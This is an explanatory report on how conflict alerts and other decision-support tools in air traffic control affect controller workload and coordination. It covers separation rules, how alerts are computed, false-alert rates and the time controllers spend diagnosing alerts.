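# Controller workload and coordination under AI decision support in air traffic control

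## How air traffic control works and where automated tools enter it

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic flowing in an orderly way between airports. Controllers follow aircraft on radar displays or through tower windows, talk to pilots by radio, and tell them when to turn, climb, descend, slow down or wait. For decades, software has labeled aircraft on radar displays, warned of aircraft on converging paths, and forecast where traffic will exceed what the available controllers can handle. Most of this software applies fixed rules that engineers wrote. Some newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its predictions from past data.

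Both kinds of tool take over some watching or calculating, but they also create work, because someone must read the output, judge whether it is right and agree with colleagues on who will act on it. The controller may end up with less work, more work, or the same amount of a different kind. The net effect has to be measured because it cannot be determined from a tool's design.

### One flight, from gate to gate

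In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control and publishes rules that set out who does what at each stage of a flight. When an airliner is preparing to leave a large airport, a tower controller reads the approved route to the pilot at the gate and checks that the pilot repeats it correctly. A ground controller then directs the aircraft along the taxiways, and a local controller, who is in charge of the runway, clears it for takeoff. A radar controller in a terminal facility takes over for the climb. Under the FAA's *Section 3. Radar Identification*, that controller may identify the aircraft by seeing its radar target within one mile of the runway end, provided the tower has notified the controller of the departure.

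From there the flight passes to an en route center, which handles traffic between airports. Centers and terminal facilities divide their airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. Sectors range from a few cubic miles near the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* The airliner crosses several sectors, then descends into the terminal airspace of its destination. A local controller handles the landing, and a ground controller directs the taxi to the gate.

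At every stage, the controller in charge must preserve the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. Either a horizontal or a vertical gap is enough. The vertical minimum is typically 1,000 feet, according to Flying. The horizontal minimum depends on the place and the radar, and the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* generally sets it at 3 nautical miles in terminal airspace near the antenna and 5 miles en route below about 60,000 feet. Among the many exceptions, aircraft lined up for the same runway may be as close as 2.5 miles under certain conditions, while a small aircraft behind one of the largest jets may need 8 miles because of the jet's wake turbulence. Any program that warns of lost separation has to apply the minimum that holds for each pair of aircraft in their location.

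When controllers of neighbouring sectors have not coordinated, each must keep radar-controlled aircraft away from the shared boundary, by 2.5 miles in most en route airspace. This is half the minimum separation, so two aircraft on opposite sides stay at least 5 miles apart even if neither controller knows the other's plan.

To send an aircraft across a sector boundary, a controller makes a handoff, which transfers responsibility for it to the next controller. The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* sets out the steps. The transferring controller offers the aircraft by telephone line or through the computer. The receiving controller checks that the target on the display matches its data block (the label showing call sign, altitude and other details), states any restrictions needed for a safe entry, and accepts. The transferring controller resolves any remaining conflicts in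 the old sector and tells the pilot to change frequency. The receiving controller must accept before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Once the handoff has begun, the transferring controller needs the other's spoken approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed. Turning the aircraft then takes a conversation between the two controllers as well as a radio call to the pilot, whether a person or a program suggested the turn.

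Automation has already changed how controllers coordinate handoffs. In en route centers, one line of the data block can carry coded control information, such as the letter H and three digits for an assigned heading. A controller who accepts the handoff is considered to have received that information. The code replaces a telephone call, but the receiving controller must read the line and ask about anything unclear.

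When an aircraft will cross only a corner of a neighbouring sector, the controller makes a "point out". The neighbouring controller approves the passage and keeps other traffic clear, but the first controller stays in radio contact with the aircraft. En route computers can transmit the request and the approval. If the neighbouring controller does not respond on the screen, the first controller has to telephone instead.

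### Two people in one sector

A busy en route sector usually has two controllers. The radar controller talks to pilots and uses the radar picture to keep aircraft apart. The planning controller, whom the FAA calls the radar associate, handles the telephone lines, arranges handoffs and point outs that the computer cannot complete, keeps the flight data in order and looks ahead for problems. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists "ensure separation" first among the duties of both controllers and assigns a planning tool called EDST to the planning controller.

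According to the same rules, there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" between positions, and the tasks in a sector remain the same whether one, two or three people work it. When traffic is light or staff are short, one controller does both jobs, an arrangement known as combined positions. A tool designed for a planning controller with time to study a screen may then be used by someone who is also handling the radio. When two people share the work, they also have to keep each other informed. If the planning controller accepts a handoff on the radar controller's behalf, for example, the radar controller must be told immediately.

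### The tools by how far ahead they look

The span of time a tool covers largely decides who reads its output and how long that person has to think about it.

| Tool | Looks ahead | Who sees the output | What that person must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Seconds to about two minutes | Radar or tower controller | Find the pair, judge the danger, then give an instruction or dismiss the alert | In service, mostly on fixed rules |
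| Conflict probe | Several minutes | Planning controller, or one person working both jobs | Decide whether the prediction deserves action, plan a change and coordinate it | In service, mostly on fixed rules |
| Suggested resolution | Minutes | Radar or planning controller | Compare the proposal with one's own plan and the surrounding traffic, then accept, amend or reject it | Machine-learning versions mainly prototypes |
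| Load-balancing tool | Hours to days | Traffic managers and supervisors | Choose delays, reroutes or changes of sectors and staffing | Older systems on fixed rules; machine learning in early use |

A conflict alert is a last-minute warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation. In its basic form, it projects their current tracks a short way forward. The alert interrupts whatever the controller is doing and may leave little time to respond. Scientific American reported that warnings flashed in the tower at least 20 seconds before the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. A separate cockpit device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, gives pilots direct instructions to climb or descend. Controllers don't operate it, but its instructions can contradict theirs.

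The conflict probe predicts losses of separation several minutes ahead, so the planning controller can look at its list between other tasks. It relies mainly on flight plans and the clearances controllers have typed in. Its predictions are only as current as those entries, which controllers have to keep up to date. The FAA requires planning controllers to enter the radar controller's instructions "when aware of those instructions". If nobody enters an instruction, the probe keeps using a path the aircraft has already left.

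Some programs also propose a turn, climb or speed change to resolve a conflict. The controller then spends effort checking the program's solution instead of devising one.

Load-balancing tools are used mainly by traffic managers, who regulate flows hours ahead and do not separate individual aircraft. The FAA's new planning platform, SMART, is one of these tools. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as machine learning rather than generative AI. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains that SMART's recommendations pass through specialists and a national command center to local managers, who decide whether to use them. The FAA's administrator told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the agency was still validating the tool and had kept it apart from the systems controllers use to separate aircraft, according to MeriTalk's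 *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

European practice looks similar. In *Automate to illuminate*, an article published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austria's Austro Control describes rule-based safety nets as mature. She says that tools for forecasting complexity, predicting human performance and supporting decisions are in "shadow trials", where they run alongside live traffic without affecting it, and in early operation at a few providers. Austro Control already computes fatigue and performance indices from live data to help with staffing and sector management. In control towers, Heathrow and Singapore's Changi airport have tested Aimee, a system that analyses camera images, radio transcripts and other data and alerts controllers to possible conflicts on the ground.

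Machine learning is most established in daily use for tasks where the main consequence of a bad recommendation is delay. Tools used closer to a potential conflict between aircraft still mostly follow fixed rules, and most of the evidence about tools at this stage comes from rule-based systems. Findings on rule-based alerts apply to learned alerts only to the extent that both make similar errors and give controllers a similar basis for checking them.

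### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the attention and time they have, so twelve aircraft may be a light workload for an experienced controller but too much for a trainee.

The easiest way to measure workload is to count the aircraft in the sector, radio calls, handoffs and keyboard entries. Researchers can also weight such features into a score for traffic complexity, adding others such as the number of crossing points between routes and of aircraft climbing or descending. Counts describe the task well but hardly describe the person doing it. For example, a poor alert adds work when a controller has to study it before concluding that it is false, but the log doesn't record that work if the controller then carries on.

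Controllers can report their own workload on rating scales. NASA-TLX, a questionnaire usually completed after a session, has six ratings covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and one's own performance. For the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, controllers give a single number every few minutes while they work. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, point out that such ratings leave gaps between samples, suffer from faulty recall and vary widely between raters. Performance scores avoid those faults but can also mislead, because controllers try harder as the task gets harder and may keep aircraft just as well separated while their spare capacity shrinks.

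Eye tracking could measure workload continuously without interrupting controllers to question them. Navia and colleagues gave 24 university students an hour of practice on an en route simulator, then six 16-minute scenarios with either six or twelve aircraft at once and three levels of complexity. Heavier traffic raised both sets of self-reported ratings, widened the students' pupils and made them blink less. Greater complexity also raised the ratings and reduced blinking but had no detectable effect on the pupils, so measuring pupil size alone would have missed a demand that the students reported.

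Blink rate and pupil size together accounted for up to 94 percent of the variance in rated workload. This high figure came from a windowless room with constant lighting, which matters because pupils also respond to light. Average pupil diameter also changed little, from 3.41 to 3.44 millimetres as traffic doubled. An earlier simulator study that the paper reviews found an increase of 0.012 millimetres for each extra aircraft, which would come to about 0.07 millimetres for the six added here. None of the students had controlled traffic before, so the exact relation may not carry over to professionals.

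Where people look gives a different kind of information. The team scripted two conflicts, and students failed them for different reasons. Those who failed with two converging aircraft had looked at them too little and mostly did nothing. Those who failed with three had looked for a long time, but their corrections were insufficient. An alert might well help someone who has not noticed a conflict. It offers much less to someone who is looking at the problem and cannot find a plan, and another signal may only give that person one more thing to deal with. Gaze data are also limited because a person can look at an aircraft without taking in its movement.

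Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Mental effort tends to strengthen some rhythms and weaken others, and researchers use those changes to estimate workload from moment to moment. Speech, jaw movements and blinks contaminate the signal, which is a problem because controllers talk for much of their work. The patterns also differ enough between people that a system often needs to be calibrated for each person. Even a clean recording can't show whether the aircraft, a colleague or the new tool is causing the workload.

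The lowest workload reading is not always the best. Trampitsch-Vink reports that studies with controllers at Austro Control found that complex traffic sharpens their focus at first, but leads to fatigue and a higher risk of error when it continues without adequate breaks. Averaging the readings over a whole shift would hide both phases.

Situation awareness means knowing what the traffic is doing, what that means and what it will do next. It needs to be measured separately from workload, because a controller who is comfortable can still be poorly informed, a particular concern when an automated tool monitors the traffic. A drop in workload alone therefore cannot show that a tool has helped. The classic test is to freeze a simulation, blank the display and ask the controller where the aircraft are and which pairs will come close. This interrupts the task and partly tests memory, although a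 skilled controller may remember few details and know exactly where to find the rest. Other researchers leave the display on and time the answers to questions asked during the work. This is closer to how controllers use their screens, but the questions add to the workload. Self-ratings are easier to collect, but people cannot report an aircraft they have failed to notice.

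## How a conflict alert is computed and why many are false

A computer generates conflict alerts by repeating a short calculation for pairs of aircraft as new position reports arrive. The systems in service mostly follow fixed rules, so engineers can often trace a false alert to a particular step. For example, the computer may have used a wrong position for an aircraft or projected a path that the aircraft was never going to fly.

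### From position reports to an alert

Radar and radio receivers deliver a series of slightly inaccurate position reports. Radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, and ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, updates every second, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* by Diack, Blundell and Li. A program called a tracker combines the reports into a track, an estimate of the aircraft's position, speed and direction.

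The tracker already involves a compromise between smoothing out errors and responding quickly. In a technical note for the FAA from about 1981, Lefferts analysed the alpha-beta filter that then supplied altitudes to the en route conflict alert. The filter predicts the next altitude and compares it with the new report, then corrects the altitude by a fixed fraction (alpha) of the difference and the climb rate in proportion to another fraction (beta). Small fractions smooth out errors in the reports, but the estimate takes longer to change when an aircraft starts to descend. Large fractions shorten that delay but let more of the errors through, so a level aircraft may briefly appear to be descending toward another one.

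*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the conflict alert algorithms as numerous and very complex, but reduces them to a few common steps. Designers choose a minimum safe distance between aircraft and a look-ahead time long enough for people to react. The program projects the tracks of both aircraft over that time, calculates the distance between them at each projected point, and raises an alert if any distance is at or below the minimum.

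If two aircraft are flying straight at constant speed, their closest horizontal approach can be calculated exactly. If **r** is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², when the distance is |**r** + **v**t|. A negative time means the aircraft are already moving apart. Height needs a separate check because the required minimum vertical separation is much smaller than the horizontal one.

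AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* describes how the American version for terminal airspace works through this. With 300 tracked aircraft there are 44,850 possible pairs, so a primary filter first discards pairs that are more than 40 seconds' flying time apart. Three rules then examine the pairs that remain:

- The linear rule projects both aircraft 40 seconds ahead on their current course, speed and climb rate. Away from airports, the thresholds are typically 1.2 nautical miles horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and they shrink considerably near a runway.
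- The maneuver rule looks for aircraft that are turning toward each other or changing their vertical speed in a way that brings them together. It can give an earlier warning than a straight projection.
- The proximity rule ignores the future and checks whether two aircraft are already too close. It backs up the linear rule, which can miss a conflict when an aircraft has only just changed course.

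Testifying as chair of the US accident investigation board, Homendy explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that each rule can raise an alert on its own and that the display looks the same whichever one fired. The en route version that AVweb describes lacks the maneuver rule, uses larger thresholds, and has a primary filter that looks 2.5 minutes ahead. It looked further ahead partly because the en route computers could need half a minute or more to check every pair of aircraft.

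The terminal thresholds are well below the usual separation minimum of 3 miles or 1,000 feet. Two aircraft at the same altitude could pass 2 miles apart, a loss of separation in most circumstances, without triggering the linear rule. That counts as a missed alert only if the tool is meant to protect the separation minimum rather than to prevent a collision.

### Planned turns, level-offs and the look-ahead time

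An invented example shows how the linear rule produces a false alert. Aircraft A is flying east, level at 5,000 feet. Aircraft B is 5 miles farther east and 1 mile farther north, flying west and descending through 6,300 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. Both are flying at 240 knots, so the east-west gap closes at 8 miles per minute, and they will pass each other in 37.5 seconds, 1 mile apart. If B keeps descending at the same rate, it will be at about 5,360 feet when they pass, 360 feet above A. Both the horizontal and vertical distances are under the thresholds and the time is under 40 seconds, so an alert appears.

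But B is cleared to descend only to 6,000 feet. Twelve seconds later it levels off, then passes 1,000 feet above A. The controller had arranged safe separation from the start, and a descent that was about to end triggered the alert.

Planned turns also cause false alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft heading toward the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. An algorithm without access to the flight plan projects both straight ahead and raises an alert, which disappears after the turn. *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) optimization for TMAs*, in its discussion of European terminal areas, notes that a straight-line projection may also detect a conflict too late when one aircraft begins to turn toward another. Some systems therefore add a curved projection once the tracker detects a turn.

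Giving the program the assigned altitude would remove the false alert for aircraft B, if the controller had typed it in. It would also remove a valid warning if B's pilot misheard the clearance and kept descending. The aircraft looks the same in both cases until it passes 6,000 feet, so a program that relies on the plan gives less protection when an aircraft deviates from it.

Designers can also shorten the look-ahead time. With a look-ahead of only 20 seconds, the program would not have raised an alert for aircraft B, because B would have levelled off before the projection reached the danger area. But if B had failed to level off, the controller would have had less time to act. Within the warning time, the controller has to look at the right part of the screen, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and say it. The pilot then has to acknowledge it and carry it out, and the aircraft needs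 time to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues use the term "hit but late" for a correct alert that leaves too little time for these steps.

Some late alerts are unavoidable. If an aircraft approaching one of two closely spaced parallel runways suddenly turns toward an aircraft approaching the other, they lose separation almost at once, and no reasonable projection could have shown the conflict before the turn.

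According to the FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that reducing the terminal look-ahead time from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might cut nuisance alerts without compromising safety. The agency then ran an eight-week simulation with controllers from several facilities. The controllers knew that the study concerned conflict alerts, but not which look-ahead time applied in each scenario, so their expectations could not affect their responses. The agency planned to publish the findings in the first half of 2024.

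### Hits, misses and the choice of a threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine distinguishes real events from similar ones when the evidence is uncertain. It gives conflict alerting four possible outcomes. An alert is a hit when the two aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted, and a false alert when they would stay separated anyway. If no alert appears, the result is a miss in the first case and a correct rejection in the second.

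Two properties of the detector determine how often it misses conflicts and how often it raises false alerts. Sensitivity is how well its evidence separates conflicts from safe pairs of aircraft, and better tracking or projections increase it. The criterion is how much evidence the detector requires before it raises an alert. Lowering the criterion catches more conflicts but also flags more safe pairs. To reduce misses without adding false alerts, engineers have to improve sensitivity.

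In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe deliberately traded misses for false alarms in two experiments with student pilots. Each condition with a simple on-off alert contained 46 conflicts and 34 safe passages. With a neutral criterion, the alert missed 10 conflicts and flagged 10 safe passages. With a lower criterion, it missed 4 and flagged 16. It was right in 60 of 80 cases under either criterion, so lowering the criterion replaced six misses with six false alarms. Sensitivity is usually measured by d′, the distance between conflicts and safe cases in units of the spread of the evidence. It was 1.33 in the neutral condition, and the counts give about 1.4 for the lower criterion.

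The theory also gives an optimal criterion. Let p be the share of pairs that are real conflicts. A detector should raise an alert when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a conflict as from a safe pair, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alert) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

The first factor raises the criterion when conflicts are rare. If one pair in a thousand is a conflict, this factor is 999, and with equal payoffs an alert would require very strong evidence. The second factor lowers the criterion when misses are very harmful. If the combined stakes in a conflict are 1,000 times those in a safe pair, β falls to about 1. The detector should then raise an alert whenever the probability of a conflict exceeds about one in a thousand, even though nearly all alerts near that threshold will be false.

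Air traffic control uses a low criterion because a miss can end in a collision, while a false alert may lead to a glance at the screen or an unnecessary turn. This reasoning is sound if the estimates of harm are right, but the harm from false alerts is easy to underestimate. The formula treats each alert separately and leaves out both its effect on the controller's response to the next one and the possibility that people will stop using the tool. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic control providers to switch their safety systems off completely. A criterion set low to avoid misses can therefore lead to missed conflicts, because a system that is off detects none.

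### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alerts

Suppose a program examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts. It detects 99 percent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe pairs. It therefore produces about 10 true alerts and, from the 9,990 safe pairs, about 100 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the alerts are true, even though the program classifies 99 percent of both groups correctly.

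If engineers reduce the share of safe pairs that the program flags to 0.1 percent, false alerts fall to about 10 and roughly half of all alerts are true. Detecting every conflict would hardly help, because it would add only a tenth of a true alert on average. With so few conflicts, the share of true alerts depends almost entirely on how often the program flags safe pairs.

Alerts look more reliable in the laboratory than in operation because conflicts are more common in experiments. In Wickens and Colcombe's low-criterion condition, 42 of 58 alerts were true, because more than half of the passing aircraft were conflicts. If one pair of aircraft in a thousand were a conflict, and the hit and false-alert rates stayed the same, about two alerts in a thousand would be true. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic systems, well over half of alerts may be false.

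The detector in the invented example flags 1 percent of safe pairs, but 91 percent of its alerts are false. Engineers often use the first percentage to compare algorithms, while a controller working with the tool experiences the second. The first percentage also depends on which pairs the engineers count. If they include aircraft hundreds of miles apart, which no program would flag, the percentage is much lower, but the controller sees the same alerts.

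### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A nuisance alert is valid by the algorithm's rules but gives the controller no useful information. It may be false, as with the aircraft about to level off, or it may concern a real conflict that the controller is already resolving. Allendoerfer and colleagues also count alerts caused by tracking errors as nuisance alerts. The table lists their seven kinds of nuisance alert and shows which would also count as false because the aircraft would have stayed separated without any action.

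| Kind of nuisance | What happens | Also false? |
|---|---|---|
| No action necessary | The aircraft would have stayed apart, for instance because one was about to turn | Yes |
| Already being resolved | The alert appears while the controller is dealing with the conflict | Usually not |
| Another sector's problem | The alert reaches a controller whose traffic it does not affect | Usually not |
| Excessive presentation | The sound or flashing is stronger or lasts longer than necessary | Either |
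| Other separation in use | The controller is relying on pilots' sight of each other or on diverging courses | Usually, under the rule in use |
| Repeat | The alert returns after the controller has acted or found that no action is needed | Either |
| Tracking error | The computer shows an aircraft that does not exist, or shows one aircraft twice | Yes |

According to Homendy, tower controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport often received conflict alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and others that continued after the controllers had acted.

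The term "false alert" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that controllers traditionally reserve it for an alert between a real target and one that does not exist. By that usage, the alert for aircraft B is a nuisance alert, since both aircraft were real. In signal detection theory, it is a false alert because no conflict would have occurred.

The definition also determines what researchers have to find out. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of US conflict alerts were nuisances, based partly on when controllers had responded. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, used radar tracks to classify 497 US alerts as true or false. An alert for a real conflict that the controller had resolved moments earlier adds to a nuisance rate, but not necessarily to a false-alert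 rate. It can be hard to establish afterward whether such an alert was false, because once the controller has turned an aircraft, researchers have to make their own projection of where it would have gone.

### Duplicate tracks in West African airspace

Diack and colleagues found an even higher rate of false alerts, mostly for a reason unrelated to planned turns. They collected all 315 short-term conflict alerts (the European name for conflict alerts) that a system in West African upper airspace recorded from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them, checking how many aircraft each alert involved and whether the distances were really below the system's limits.

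Only two of the 315 alerts were valid. The 313 false alerts make up 99.4 percent of the total, although the paper gives 99.9 percent in one place and 99.99 percent in others. In 229 cases, only one aircraft was present. The system had failed to merge the aircraft's radar track with its ADS-B track, so it raised an alert between what it took to be two aircraft in almost the same place. Another 29 alerts involved only pairs of these duplicate tracks, with no real aircraft at the reported positions.

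A higher alert criterion would do little to prevent false alerts caused by duplicate tracks of one aircraft. The two tracks show the same altitude and almost no distance between them, which looks like the strongest possible evidence of a conflict. Engineers have to correct how the system merges tracks before it calculates conflicts.

The remaining 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft with enough separation. Diack and colleagues attribute them to the system's configuration in one passage and to controllers' habits in another. Some controllers closed an aircraft's electronic flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of active flights they had to manage. One alert involved a departing aircraft at 37,000 feet and an arriving one at 36,000 feet. At these heights, 1,000 feet of separation is enough only for aircraft with approved altitude equipment.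 Without the flight record, the system may have had no evidence of that approval and applied a 2,000-foot minimum instead. If so, the configuration and the habit together caused the alert, which controllers then had to examine.

Even within this one set of alerts, the false alert rate depends on the definition. It is 82 percent (258 of 315) if only alerts for nonexistent targets count as false, and above 99 percent if every alert for safely separated traffic does. The lower figure falls within the range that Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated for American nuisance alerts, but the West African figure counts tracking errors, while the American one includes real conflicts that controllers were already handling.

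Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, ten said the alerts reduced their situation awareness, and three reported no effect. When an alert appeared, 19 usually analysed it before acknowledging it, while seven simply suppressed it because such alerts were so frequent.

These answers show that controllers find the alerts burdensome, but not how much work the alerts add. The survey collected yes-or-no judgements and had no comparison group working with a reliable system. The log contains slightly less than one alert a day for the whole airspace, so a large increase in workload over a shift seems unlikely. An alert may still be a burden during the minute it takes to examine, especially in heavy traffic. None of the 315 alerts involved an actual incident. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have been anticipating conflicts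 with the help of other, more accurate tools, including a conflict probe. The log doesn't show how many conflicts the system missed, because a missed conflict leaves no entry.

### Judging detectors that use machine learning

The American and West African alerts came from rule-based systems. Diack and colleagues propose exploring machine learning to reduce false alerts, although the work they cite dealt with security alerts on computer networks. In air traffic, a learned detector might help most with planned turns and level-offs. If arrivals usually turn at a particular point, a program trained on recorded flights could project that turn instead of a straight line. But it could do worse than a straight-line projection when an aircraft deviates from the usual pattern, which is when controllers most need a warning.

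Suitable training data are hard to obtain because controllers prevent most conflicts before they happen. Developers can simulate conflicts, or shift recorded flights in time so that their paths meet, but the resulting traffic may differ from real traffic. They can also label a recorded pair of flights as a conflict whenever an older program predicts one, but a detector trained on these labels learns to reproduce the older program's false alerts along with its correct ones.

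A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of such a detector. In the invented traffic, with 10 conflicts among 10,000 pairs, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate. Developers often avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of conflicts and safe pairs. If a detector classified 99 percent of each group correctly, 99 percent of its alerts would be true on such a test, but only 9 percent would be true in the invented traffic. For nine in ten alerts to be true there, the detector could flag only about one safe pair in 9,000.

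Measuring the miss rate also takes a large test. A detector would have to catch about 300 independent conflicts in a row before its developers could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 percent. If one pair of aircraft in a thousand is in conflict, they would need about 300,000 pairs from ordinary traffic to find that many conflicts.

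## Working out why an alert fired

When a conflict alert appears, the controller must work out how serious the danger is, whether someone has already dealt with it and what to do next. This takes time whether the alert is true or false. The alerts that American accident investigators and the FAA's design researchers have examined follow fixed rules, so a person with enough time could work out why each one fired.

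### From the sound to the decision

In the earlier invented example, aircraft B is descending through 6,300 feet toward aircraft A, which is level at 5,000. The controller has cleared B only to 6,000 feet, and the two aircraft will pass in 37.5 seconds. When the alert starts, the controller is about to turn a third aircraft, C, onto its final approach.

The controller first has to notice the alert. In an American terminal facility, a rapid beeping sounds, the letters CA flash on the display, and a list shows the two aircraft in red. En route centers have only the flashing, according to *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021), an FAA-funded report. An en route controller looking at another part of the screen may therefore see the alert late, and the report cites research in which a heavier workload narrowed people's field of view. A controller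 can hear an alert while looking elsewhere, but one who is talking to a pilot still has to finish before responding. According to Homendy, the controller on duty before the Washington collision in January 2025 responded about six seconds after the alert began, partly because he was completing an exchange with another helicopter.

The controller next has to find which two aircraft triggered the alert. The beeping is the same for any pair, so the controller has to look for the flashing letters or read the list, and a tower controller may first have to look away from the window. The controller then checks the two aircraft's altitudes and directions, and whether either is climbing or descending. For A and B, the controller sees opposite headings and 1,300 feet of vertical separation that is shrinking fast.

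Whether this is dangerous depends on what the controller has already told B to do. If someone has typed the assigned altitude into the data block, the controller can check it at a glance. Otherwise the controller has to remember the instruction, or ask the partner who may have arranged it. Poor radio reception makes such details harder to remember. Ruskin and colleagues describe an experiment in which young adults remembered long strings of digits less well when the speech was distorted, apparently because understanding it took up some of their working memory.

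The controller can now infer that the program projected B's descent past the planned level-off. The controller should probably leave both aircraft alone, but check about 12 seconds after the alert began that B has stopped descending, in case the pilot misheard the clearance. An alert can therefore give the controller something more to remember even when it requires no instruction to a pilot.

Meanwhile, the controller has not yet told aircraft C to turn. Suppose the instruction was due 5 seconds after the alert started and the controller gives it after 15 seconds. At 180 knots, C has flown half a mile too far. The controller may now need a sharper turn to bring it back, and perhaps a speed change for the aircraft behind.

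Recordings show when an alert started and when the controller next spoke, but not how long each of these steps took. They also reveal little about the alerts that a controller examined and left alone. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, cite an estimate that 62 percent of en route conflict alerts and 44 percent of terminal ones needed no intervention. When controllers did act, they acted before the alert in 67 percent of cases, according to the analysis by Allendoerfer and colleagues that Homendy summarises. Many alerts therefore fire because the program has not yet detected the controller's solution. The controller still has to confirm that the alert concerns the same two aircraft and that the solution is working.

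### Getting back to the interrupted task

After an interruption, people need a moment to remember what they were doing and how far they had got. Psychologists call this the resumption lag. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin take the idea from 2002 work by Altmann and Trafton and apply it to controllers returning to a task after an alert. The lag adds to the time each alert takes up, but it comes after the alert has gone, so a measurement that stops when the controller acknowledges the alert will miss it.

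A half-typed entry or an unanswered pilot will often remind the controller to return to an interrupted task, but there may be no such reminder for a task the controller has planned and not yet started. For example, a controller might plan to climb an aircraft as soon as it has passed some crossing traffic. The cue is a particular arrangement of targets on the screen, and if it comes and goes while the controller is studying A and B, the climb may be late or never happen. Remembering to do something at a future moment, known as prospective memory, is especially easily disrupted by alerts because the controller has to recognise the moment as well as remember the task.

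Noise can also make it harder to work out why an alert fired. Ruskin and colleagues cite research in which irrelevant sounds disrupted attention and prospective memory, and the disruption did not fade with repeated exposure. If that holds in a radar room, controllers could learn to disregard a frequent alert and still lose concentration each time it sounds, and an alert for one position would also disturb colleagues at the next. However, the experiments involved tasks such as proofreading, and controllers have years of practice at working through noise. Overhearing a colleague's conversation can also warn them of traffic that will soon be theirs, so making the room quieter could remove useful information.

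### One signal for different dangers

The terminal alert is the same whichever of the three rules fired, so the controller has to judge its severity. Suppose the alert for A and B appears together with one for two aircraft that are half a mile apart at the same altitude and turning toward each other. A and B have over half a minute and a planned level-off, while the other pair needs an instruction at once. Because the alerts don't indicate which pair to examine first, the controller may start with A and B and use up most of the time available for the other pair.

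*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation to the US accident investigation board, also criticises the alert for being presented in the same way however severe the conflict is. The board concluded that clearer cues to severity would reduce controllers' mental load and probably speed up their response to the most critical alerts. This is the investigators' judgement, and they did not test a redesigned alert.

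An FAA manager told investigators that available software improvements could give each of the three rules its own color or sound, according to Homendy. The controller would no longer have to infer which rule had fired, but the rule is only a rough guide to severity. The proximity rule can fire for two aircraft that are already moving apart, and the linear rule can fire with 35 seconds left or with 5. To show severity, the program would have to display information such as the time until the aircraft pass and the distance that will then separate them. Controllers would need such a display even more with a detector trained on past data, because it has no short list of rules from which they could infer the cause.

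### What the alerts save and what they cost

A simple sum gives the net effect on the controller's time:

time saved per hour = watching time saved − (alerts per hour × time per diagnosis).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a controller receives 12 alerts an hour and spends 15 seconds diagnosing each. Diagnosis then takes 3 minutes an hour. If the tool saves 5 minutes of watching, the controller gains 2 minutes, but at 20 alerts an hour the gain is gone. If each interruption also adds 5 seconds of resumption lag, the 12 alerts take 4 minutes and the tool breaks even at only 15 alerts an hour. Without that lag, halving the time per diagnosis helps as much as halving the number of alerts.

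A conflict alert may save controllers almost no time. Ruskin and colleagues point out that controllers do not wait for the program to find a conflict. They remain responsible for separation, and a warning less than a minute ahead comes too late for them to plan traffic around it. The 3 minutes are then spent on protection against a rare collision, and it makes little sense to justify the alert as a way of saving labour. A conflict probe predicts conflicts far enough ahead to replace some watching, so it could save substantial time.

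An hourly average also doesn't show when the alerts arrive. The 12 alerts take 3 minutes, or 5 percent of the hour. But if 8 of them come in the busiest ten minutes, they take 2 minutes, or 20 percent of that period. If other work already fills eight and a half of those minutes, the controller has ten and a half minutes of work to do in ten, and some of it has to wait. The other 4 alerts take only 2 percent of the remaining fifty minutes.

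Such bunching is likely because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the chances for a projection to cross a threshold. Radio calls and handoffs increase at the same time. But any monitoring time the tool saves may fall partly in quiet periods, when the controller already had time to spare. Controllers can therefore save time over a whole shift and still be seriously short of it during the peak.

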